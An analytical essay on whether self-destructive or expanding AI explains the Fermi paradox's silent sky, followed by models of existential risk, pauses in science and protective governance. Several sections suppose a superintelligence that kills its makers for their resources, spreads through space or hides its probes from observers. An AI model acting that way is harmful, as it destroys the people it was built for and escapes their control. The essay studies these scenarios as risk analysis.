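A superintelligence that killed its makers and spread through space would itself have passed the Great Filter, whatever it was made of. It would have a reason to spread, because more energy and materials would help it with almost any open-ended goal. We should therefore either see it or have died when it arrived. Hanson made the same point in a brief aside, writing that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible".

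Suppose 100,000 civilisations reached our stage, and nine in ten of them built an AI that destroyed them and then spread. The works of 90,000 expanding AIs would be visible in the sky. Since we see none, either very few civilisations reached our stage or very few of them ended this way. The more confident we are that the Great Filter lies ahead of us, the less we should expect an expanding AI to be the main danger.

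The objection does not imply that AI is safe. If humanity is the only civilisation that ever reached this stage, the sky would be silent today even if we had a 90% chance of building an AI that destroyed us and spread.

The table shows what follows if spreading machines would be visible. An AI that sends out self-copying probes and then fails counts as having spread.

| Makers | AI | Do machines spread? | Is the sky empty? |
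|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | Survives | Yes | No |
| Survive | Survives | No | Only if the makers stay home too |
| Survive | Fails | No | Only if the makers stay home |
| Die | Survives | Yes | No |
| Die | Survives | No | Yes |
| Die | Fails | No | Yes |

If an AI outlives its makers, their self-destruction explains why they never spread, but not why a working AI with a whole planet's resources never left. Self-destruction alone can therefore explain the silence only if the AI destroys itself too.

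### Machines that stay at home

An AI might not want to expand into space. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, describes this idea, which Sergey Popov proposed in a Russian-language article in May 2026. Popov expects civilisations to leave more and more of their complex decisions to AI. People might want to settle the galaxy for prestige or romance, but a rational AI would not consider these good reasons. This would explain the silence without self-destruction.

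Ivliev replies that what is rational depends on the goal. An AI that cared nothing for prestige might still want a backup in case a war or an accident destroyed everything at home. Let p be the chance of such a disaster per billion years, V the value the civilisation places on its survival and knowledge, and c the cost of sending backups to other stars. If V and c are on the same scale and the backups would work, they are worth sending when

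pV > c

Sending probes to other stars could take very little energy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly the energy of the sunlight that passes through one square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. A civilisation that launched one probe a year could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years in 10,000 years.

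This does not prove that every AI would send backups, because an AI might place no value on the distant future. But Popov's explanation works only if all of them stay at home, so a single exception would be enough for Ivliev's objection to hold.

An AI with a limited goal might still spread into space. One commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* imagines an AI whose task is to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It might stimulate everyone's brain into permanent bliss, blow up the Sun and shut itself down. Another commenter replies that an AI trying to maximise its chance of success would first send out probes to make sure the Sun stayed destroyed. An AI would reliably stay at home only if it accepted a good enough chance of success or treated expansion as undesirable. Menezes's inert superintelligence would also stay at home, but it might leave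 its makers alive to spread without it.

Machines might also stop working when their makers die out. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) combines this idea with the proposal that intelligent species choose to have fewer and fewer children. He expects machines to remain tools that do what people want, and to stop when nobody is left to need them.

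He argues that machines probably never become conscious, because if they did, we would see them colonising the universe, and we do not. This is circular as an explanation of the silence, because the claim about machines is itself inferred from the silence. Machines might also be able to spread without consciousness. Bacteria spread without any sign of it, and a probe could follow instructions to copy itself.

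Dougan's forecast also leaves ample time to launch such a probe. He calculates that if women eventually have 1.35 children each on average, the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and fall to 10,000 around the year 3000. For more than nine centuries, people would have increasingly capable machines and a strong reason to worry about their own disappearance. The explanation works only if no declining civilisation ever builds a machine that carries on without it. Sandberg and colleagues observe that people usually consider explanations like this because they would account for the silence, rather than because independent evidence supports them.

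### Machines that spread unseen

Machines may have already spread without our noticing. Ivliev argues that an AI would probably expand quietly, with small probes that hibernate for long periods, use little power and avoid planets with life. Searches for galaxies that give off large amounts of waste heat would not find such probes.

But Ivliev thinks a better explanation for the silence than hidden machines is that no old civilisation within reach of us ever developed an industry in space that machines could maintain and extend by themselves. By his rough estimate, humanity is 50 to 200 years from that stage. He estimates that a single old civilisation could reach every star in its part of the galaxy within about ten million years, so we might expect to find at least a few old probes in the solar system. To remain hidden, all the machines of all such civilisations would have to avoid large-scale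 resource use and stay too faint for us to detect.

This might show where the filter is, but not what it is. AI might destroy civilisations before they reach that stage, but so might war, or there might never have been any civilisations nearby. If Ivliev is right, there might be probes on the Moon, on asteroids or in stable orbits. If we searched these places carefully and found none, quiet expansion would become less likely.

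Fear could give machines a stronger reason to hide. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) discusses the "dark forest" hypothesis, named after a novel by Cixin Liu. A civilisation cannot be sure of a stranger's intentions, and a weak stranger might suddenly acquire much better technology. The safest policy may therefore be to stay silent and destroy any civilisation it discovers. Naudé supports this with a simple game, but he assigns a reward for striking first and none for replying peacefully, so the result follows directly from the rewards he chose.

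Another commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* offers a more useful game. A hundred players sit in separate rooms, and nobody knows which of them is the strongest. Each can expand or hide. If the strongest player expands, they win a large prize and the others get nothing. If the strongest hides, everyone who hid wins a small prize and everyone who expanded gets nothing.

Suppose everyone else hides. If you hide too, you are sure of the small prize, while expanding gives you a 1 in 100 chance of the large one. If the small prize is worth 1 and the large prize 50, expanding is worth only 0.5 on average, so hiding is better. But the galaxy has about 100 billion stars. To an AI that valued each as much as its own, a 1 in 100 chance of having them all would be worth a billion times as much as keeping one. Hiding suits cautious players with modest goals, which probably does not describe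 an AI that had killed its makers for their resources.

Machines could also go unseen because they travel almost as fast as the light that would reveal them. An AI that crossed the galaxy at 99.9% of the speed of light would take 100,100 years, compared with 100,000 for light, so somebody on the far side would have only a century's warning. At 1% of the speed of light, the warning would be almost ten million years. But speed does not explain why no such AI has already arrived. If civilisations were common, older ones would have had billions of years to send one out, and we would be very lucky that none had reached Earth before humans evolved.

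### The first to expand

In *"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Berezin suggests that the silence exists because the first civilisation to travel between stars removes all the others. It need not be hostile and might destroy them without noticing, much as builders destroy an anthill. This civilisation could be a species or a rogue AI that fills one star system after another with copies of itself.

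A civilisation travelling near the speed of light could fill the galaxy in little more than 100,000 years, but intelligent life took about 3.5 billion years to evolve on Earth. The first civilisation would therefore usually finish before a second could start. We exist, so no civilisation has filled our galaxy yet. Berezin concludes that we are probably the first, and that humanity or its machines will probably eliminate everyone who might have come later. He considers this even worse than extinction and hopes he is wrong.

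Berezin's explanation has a great advantage over the others because it needs only one AI to expand, while they need every AI to fail, stay at home or hide. But it also requires us to be the first civilisation, and at Garrett's rate of one new civilisation per century, the first would almost certainly have appeared billions of years ago. Observer selection explains why we do not find ourselves in a galaxy that another civilisation has already filled, but not why our galaxy stayed empty for so long. Civilisations would probably have to be very rare for that to happen, and their rarity would be enough to explain the silence by itself.

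Naudé describes a related model by Hanson and colleagues, who think humanity appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe. They suggest that expanding civilisations will eventually fill the available space and prevent later ones from arising. We might meet an expanding civilisation in about 500 million years. In both models, the sky is silent because the expansion has not reached us, rather than because civilisations have destroyed themselves.

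A later argument by Berezin does make expansion self-destructive. *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions* (Berezin, 2019) defines an agent as anything that tries to maximise its future options, which leads it to hoard matter. The richest agent can invest the most, so its lead keeps growing. If it starts with 1% more than a rival, and each round multiplies each agent's wealth by a factor proportional to its starting wealth, it will have almost three times as much after 100 rounds and about 21,000 times as much after 1,000. To protect its matter from thieves, the agent packs it into a sphere, which has the smallest surface for its volume. Once the sphere is massive enough, it collapses into a black hole.

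Berezin applies this to self-copying probes as well, so it would cover both the probes and their makers. He explains why nobody would prevent such a predictable disaster by comparing it to an arms race that no participant can safely leave. But an agent could keep its matter in several spheres far apart, and losing some of it to thieves would be better than falling into a black hole. The hoard would also need to contain more matter than the Sun, and a civilisation that gathered so much would already have changed its surroundings in ways that astronomers might notice.

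### Machines that destroy themselves

The nuclear war Garrett describes could destroy both makers and machines if it came while the machines still depended on people to run power stations and replace broken parts. This is the simplest way for AI to leave a planet silent. But it explains the silence only if the timing is right everywhere. Survivors can rebuild and try again if the war comes too early or kills too few people, and the machines can manage without people if it comes too late.

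A superintelligence might also be too unstable to last. In the online post *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, Raiden (2016) imagines an AI whose goal changes whenever the AI examines it, or whose goals contradict one another. Most such systems would crash. But developers trying to make them more stable might build one that could become very powerful before breaking down. It might then act so erratically that it destroyed itself and its makers.

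A commenter, Turchin, objected that the AI might build simple self-copying probes before it broke down, and that these could keep spreading because they would have no complicated goals to go wrong. Some of the AI's makers might also survive and travel to the stars without AI. To explain the silence, every such AI must have failed in the same way, which he found implausible if there had been 100,000 of them.

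Raiden answered that not every AI had to fail, only enough to make our observations reasonably likely. He thought an AI would gain access to nuclear weapons and other destructive technologies long before it could build a probe, and that any probe clever enough to colonise the universe might inherit the same flaw. His first point is fair, but it makes little practical difference. For there to be a 50% chance that none of 100,000 independent AIs sends out a successful probe, each can have at most about a 1 in 144,000 chance of doing so.

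To explain the silence, an AI must also be able to destroy a whole civilisation but unable to keep itself running or launch one lasting probe. The GPT-5-mini agents in Emergence World died because they neglected to restore their energy, but agents like that would not have overpowered their makers first. An AI that could defeat a civilisation would probably be better at noticing and repairing its own faults.

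Raiden suggests that different unstable AI designs might all develop the same fatal behaviour. Such a shared cause could explain the silence far better than 100,000 separate accidents. But nobody has shown that such a behaviour exists, and every civilisation would still have to build the AI. Another commenter, James Miller, points out that many humans already fear AI, so other species might decide not to develop it. Raiden replies that a persuasive but subtly flawed proof of safety might convince them all. Miller also imagines a planet with a single ruler who lives for a thousand years and can ban any research he dislikes. If he banned AI but allowed spaceships, his people alone could end the silence.

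## What self-made catastrophe would mean for long-term risk

If intelligence tends to destroy itself, that affects both how long humanity can expect to survive and the value of making this century safer. That value depends more on whether the danger will pass than on how great it is now.

### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many worlds go through a "time of perils". A species discovers science, quickly invents things that could destroy it, and either learns to limit their use or dies. The philosopher Toby Ord takes a similar view of humanity in *The Precipice* (2020), where he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period.

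Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows how much depends on this hypothesis. He begins with a simple model in which the risk never falls. Each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next one too is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

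V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

We can check the sum by multiplying the series by 1 − r, which removes its first term, so V − (1 − r)V = v(1 − r). The left side is rV, so V = v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose somebody removes all of this century's risk but leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. Humanity is certain to get this century, worth v, and then faces the same prospects as today, worth 4v, so the total rises only from 4v to 5v. The gain is v whatever the risk r is, because the prospects after this century are worth v(1 − r)/r, the same as the original total. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk gains fv, so cutting the risk from 20% to 10% is worth as much as cutting it from 2% to 1%.

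A century of life for eight billion people is still an enormous gain, but tiny reductions in risk no longer look overwhelmingly important. Cutting this century's risk by a trillionth of its size would be worth about ten months of one person's life, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

The result changes if later centuries are more valuable than this one, but not by much when the risk is high. If each century is worth v more than the last, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth gains 0.5v instead of 0.1v. Cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth gains 50v, because humanity is likely to reach the more valuable centuries when the risk is that low.

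### If the danger passes

A fall in later risk makes a much greater difference. Suppose this century has a 20% risk and every later century has a smaller risk s. If humanity were certain to survive this century, the future, including this century, would be worth v/s. It now has only an 80% chance of that future, so removing this century's risk gains 0.2 × v/s, which is 200v if s is 0.1%.

The table uses Thorstad's formula to show how much humanity would gain from removing all of this century's risk, depending on how long the dangerous period lasts.

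| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20v | 16v | 3.6v | 1v |
| 0.1% | 200v | 160v | 28v | 1v |
| 0.01% | 2,000v | 1,600v | 269v | 1v |

The gain nearly disappears in the last column because making this century safe still leaves 49 dangerous ones. Humanity's chance of surviving all 49 would be about 1 in 56,000.

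We can use the same numbers to compare what follows if the claim that intelligence destroys itself is true, partly true or false:

- **True.** Invention keeps the risk at 20% per century for as long as humanity lasts. The future is worth 4v, and making this century safe adds v.
- **Partly true.** Invention is dangerous now, but within a century people learn to control it, and the risk falls to 0.01%. The future is worth 8,000v, and making this century safe adds 2,000v.
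- **False.** Invention poses no such danger, and the risk is already 0.01% per century. The future is worth 9,999v, and making this century safe again adds only v.

Protecting the present century is most valuable if the danger is real but temporary. If the danger is permanent, people would do better to change whatever keeps causing it. For example, cutting the risk from 20% to 2% in every century would raise the value of the future from 4v to 49v, where v is the value of one century.

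Nobody knows which case is right, which weakens Thorstad's argument. Even with only a 1% chance of the temporary danger in this example, and a 99% chance that making this century safe adds v, the expected gain is about 21v. The expected gain is modest only if a short time of perils is very improbable, not just less likely than the alternatives.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) criticises calculations that focus on the total risk over humanity's whole future instead of the risk in each period. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep existential risk to about 1 in 14 million per century throughout that time.

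### Surviving the next invention

Pessimists usually think the risk is high because people have invented powerful new technologies. Thorstad points out that future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise rather than fall. If the danger comes from invention itself, surviving one technology does not end it, because people might learn to stop engineered viruses and then invent something worse. In the models of repeated gambles, humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

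Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to justify expecting a large fall in risk, and he tries to put a limit on the effect of greater unity. If a government that represents 5% of the world's people started to care equally about everyone, preventing extinction would become at most 20 times as important to it. This is a useful limit on how much more a government would care, but risk could fall by a larger factor, because two rivals that trusted each other might have no reason to build a dangerous weapon.

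Growing wealth might also lead people to spend more on safety. Thorstad criticises Aschenbrenner's original model of this process because it treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists worry about technology. In the later model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, new technology raises the hazard, which partly meets this objection. But Thorstad's other objection still applies. Every country benefits when one country makes the world safer, so each would prefer to leave the expense to the others.

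Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, but Ord estimates the combined risk from all natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. Thorstad doubts that a few settlers on Mars could resist a superintelligence that had taken over Earth. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, because any danger would take years to reach them, but people are unlikely to build them for many millennia.

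### Whether an aligned superintelligence would end the peril

Thorstad deliberately leaves aside the possibility that artificial intelligence will end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. This is probably the best hope for a rapid and lasting fall in risk, but it requires a superintelligence that pursues the goals its makers intended.

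Such an AI might foresee dangers that people miss. It could study a proposed experiment thoroughly before anyone ran it, and develop a vaccine before anyone could make the virus. It might also help rivals cooperate. Governments often break agreements because they cannot tell whether the other side is cheating, but AI systems that could inspect one another's programs might make promises that each could verify.

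Klotz thinks an AI would inherit the dangers of general intelligence even if it wanted exactly what its makers wanted. It would also invent things faster. For example, if people made ten risky inventions per century and each had a 1% chance of destroying them, the risk per century would be about 10%. If an AI made each invention ten times safer but produced a thousand of them per century, the risk would rise to about 63%.

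The AI could still improve humanity's chances of survival in the long run. If only a thousand risky inventions are possible, people working without the AI would take 10,000 years to make them all and would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving. With the AI, humanity would face all of the danger within a century but have a 37% chance of surviving. Faster invention also shortens the time people live with a dangerous technology before somebody finds a defence. But if the risky inventions never run out, making each one ten times safer only postpones ruin. To prevent it, the AI would have to keep lowering the risk of each new invention or stop making risky ones.

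An aligned superintelligence would not be guaranteed to end the risk of self-made catastrophe, because that depends at least as much on who controls it as on how much it can foresee. An AI that did what a government wanted might help that government win an arms race, so several aligned AIs with rival owners could be as dangerous as the rivals themselves. A single AI in charge of everything would avoid this problem, but then one mistake could harm everyone, and nobody could correct it.

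### Clancy's model of a pause in science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) tries to determine whether it would be better to slow down biology if new knowledge is dangerous. He divides the future into two periods. In the first, death rates follow past trends. In the second, the "time of perils", small groups can engineer viruses much deadlier than natural ones, and everybody has an extra chance d of dying each year. He assumes that this period begins around 2038.

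Clancy compares two worlds, one where science continues as usual and one where it stops for a year. The pause delays the time of perils by a year, but by his estimate it also lowers income by about 0.25% in every later year and sets back progress in health by about seven months. Discoveries take about 20 years to become technologies and another 54 to spread across the world, so these losses take 74 years to appear on average, while an engineered virus could spread in weeks.

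He explains the trade-off with a parent who cares about one child and one grandchild. Let U be the value of a whole life.

1. A year of science exposes the child to one more dangerous year. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2dU.
2. Only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit. The extra income makes the grandchild's life about 0.125% better, and the longer lifespan adds about 0.26%, so the gain is about 0.0039U.
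3. The gain equals the loss when d is about 0.19%. If the extra risk of death is lower than this, the parent should want science to continue.

Clancy's full models give break-even values of 0.13% and 0.15%, depending on how science affects health. Covid-19 killed roughly 0.1% of the world's population in 2021, so a pause would be worthwhile only if the danger were worse than that every year.

To estimate the actual danger, Clancy uses a tournament in which superforecasters, who had a good record in earlier forecasting competitions, and experts in biological security debated and forecast existential risks. The table shows what he derives from their forecasts. The return is the value of a dollar spent on science relative to a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and would be 69 without a time of perils.

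| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths per year, as a share of the population | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Return on science, ignoring extinction | 68 | 48 |
| Yearly chance of extinction | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Value of the long-run future above which a pause is better | 19,000 to 91,000 years | 95 to 472 years |

If we count only deaths, science is clearly worth continuing even on the experts' forecasts. But extinction would also destroy the long-run future. Clancy measures the value of that future in years of present human wellbeing, and on the experts' forecasts, a value of more than a few centuries would justify a pause in science.

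Thorstad's formula implies that humanity should be more careful now if it expects to be safer later, because its future is then worth more. If humanity faces a 20% risk in every century, its future is worth about 400 years, which is close to the experts' threshold. If the risk is only 0.1% per century, the future is worth about 100,000 years, and a pause would be better even on the superforecasters' numbers.

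Clancy thinks there is about a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. One reason is that the forecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. Another is that people who are pessimistic about one risk seem to be pessimistic about others. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance of a natural disaster killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, compared with 0.01% among the least worried third. However, only 14 of the experts specialised in biological security, and nobody will know for decades which group was right.

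The result also depends on what a pause can achieve. If scientists have already published everything a terrorist needs, it is too late for a pause to delay the danger. Researchers quickly turned to AIDS and Covid-19 when those diseases appeared, so faster science might also end the time of perils sooner. Clancy gives each of these possibilities a 50% chance. He therefore estimates only about a 6% chance (25% × 50% × 50%) that faster science is not worth the extinction risk, but he recognises that the losses in this case could outweigh the gains in all the others.

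His model covers a single new danger, which a pause only postpones. If every major invention has its own chance of destroying its makers, a year without science delays them all without making any of them safer. A pause can reduce the eventual risk if people use the time to prepare, as OpenAI did when it tightened its security during the pauses of 2026.

### Four ways to protect a vulnerable world

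Bostrom considers what else might protect a world in which some inventions destroy civilisation by default. He discusses four remedies:

- **Restricting technology.** Stopping all invention would require control over inventors everywhere, and Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Limited restrictions are more promising. Governments could, for example, discourage research into using lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear weapons easier to build.
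- **Changing what people want.** If a single person could destroy the world, halving the number of people who wanted to would help very little. Bostrom guesses that it might reduce the risk from such weapons by 5% or 10%. But if only a few governments had a dangerous weapon, making those governments less hostile could help a great deal.
- **Preventive policing.** A state could watch everybody closely enough to stop an attack while somebody was still preparing it.
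- **Global governance.** A world authority could make states disarm, inspect their weapons sites and stop any of them from leaving dangerous individuals unsupervised.

Bostrom thinks the first two offer only limited protection. Policing is the main remedy for "easy nukes", and global governance for a "safe first strike", in which rival states cannot trust each other. Some dangers would require both. If one person could release a virus that killed billions, a single country that refused to police its citizens could endanger all the others.

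He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far policing might go. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers intervene if they see something suspicious. He calculates that this would cost less than 1% of world economic output if each tag cost about $140 a year.

The obvious objection is that such powers could lead to tyranny. A dictator could use the tags to find every opponent, and a world government that fell into the wrong hands would have no rivals to resist it. A tyranny that lasted forever could also count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose most of its potential.

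Bostrom accepts that the danger is serious and does not conclude that states should build such a system. He replies that the vulnerability of civilisation is one reason for stronger policing and global governance, to weigh against the reasons not to have them. This reason is stronger the more probable the vulnerability is. He adds that it supports only the power to prevent acts that almost everyone condemns, not control over people's lives in general.

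Whether surveillance and a world government would reduce total risk depends on how likely they are to lead to permanent tyranny. Suppose they would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe from 20% to 5%, but a surviving civilisation might fall under such a tyranny. If the chance of that were 10%, the total risk would fall to 14.5%, but if it were 20%, the total would rise to 24%. Restricting a power to its intended purpose is also much harder than describing that purpose. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

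These remedies also work least well against unforeseen accidents, which best fit the claim that intelligence destroys itself. Police cannot recognise an experiment as dangerous if nobody knows that it is, and a united world would run it for the same reasons as a divided one. A world authority could require more safety reviews, but to catch these accidents it would have to review research that looked harmless.

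### Choosing which inventions come first

People may be able to reduce the danger without giving up any technology, by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom uses the term differential technological development for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Even if people eventually invent everything they can, it is better to have a vaccine before the virus than afterwards.

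Suppose a new weapon has a 2% chance of destroying civilisation each year until somebody develops a defence. Civilisation has a 67% chance of surviving until then if the defence takes 20 years, and a 90% chance if it takes five.

Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that helpful and harmful technologies lie so close together that any separation between them would probably disappear within a decade. But Clancy notes that a delay of even a few years could be valuable, especially if advanced AI is about to provide better defences. In that case, speeding up biology could be a mistake, because dangerous viruses might arrive before the AI that could help stop them.

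It can also be hard to tell whether a technology is protective. A machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Thorstad reports that leading pessimists, including Ord, oppose research into deflecting asteroids because its military and commercial uses could be more dangerous than the asteroids. Choosing a safer order in which to develop technologies requires some idea of what each one will do, so this approach also offers little protection against an accident that nobody foresees.

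### If the filter lies ahead

Estimates of humanity's risk would rise sharply if we had good reason to think the Great Filter lay ahead of us and was deadly. Grace (2010) argues in *SIA doomsday* that our own existence is such a reason. Her argument relies on the self-indication assumption (SIA), which favours worlds with more observers like us.

Suppose that before applying this rule, we are 99.9% confident that the filter is behind us and that humanity has a 20% chance of destroying itself. We give the remaining 0.1% to a world where a thousand times as many civilisations reach our stage and practically all of them then die. The overall risk is about 20%. Under the SIA, we multiply the second world's weight by a thousand, so the two worlds become about equally likely and the risk rises to about 60%. If the second world had a million times as many civilisations at our stage, the risk would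 be about 99.9%.

Other rules can also raise the estimate. Synthetic Zero's *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015) quotes the summary of a longer work by Grace, which applies three rival rules to the filter. Two always imply a greater risk of extinction than we would otherwise expect, and the third, the self-sampling assumption, does so only under some assumptions. It gives more weight to worlds where a larger share of all people are in our position. Most people who ever live will live at about our stage if nearly every civilisation dies then, but almost everyone will live later if some civilisations survive and fill the galaxy.

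The main reason to reject Grace's argument is that the SIA can outweigh almost any evidence. If physicists had two equally plausible theories, and one predicted a trillion times as many observers as the other, someone who followed the SIA would be almost certain of the theory with more observers before the physicists ran any experiments. In the same way, the SIA can turn a very small suspicion that humanity is doomed into near-certainty, without anybody discovering a dangerous technology. Defenders can reply that other rules have strange consequences too, so this is a strong reason to doubt the SIA but not proof that it is wrong.

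The argument also has problems for those who accept the SIA. *SIA won't doom you*, an online essay by an early supporter who changed his mind, points out that the silence depends on time as well as on the filter. If most civilisations reached our stage only recently, they might not have had time to spread, and the silence would not mean that they were about to die. Grace's conclusion holds only if many of them reached our stage long enough ago that we would see signs of them if they had survived.

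Simulations could also change the conclusion. If advanced civilisations can simulate people like us on computers, a world where some civilisations survive and run a great many simulations may contain far more such people than a world where all civilisations die out early. The SIA would then favour the world with survivors. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* raises this objection. But we would then also have to believe that we are probably in a simulation ourselves, and the empty sky we see might tell us very little about the real one.
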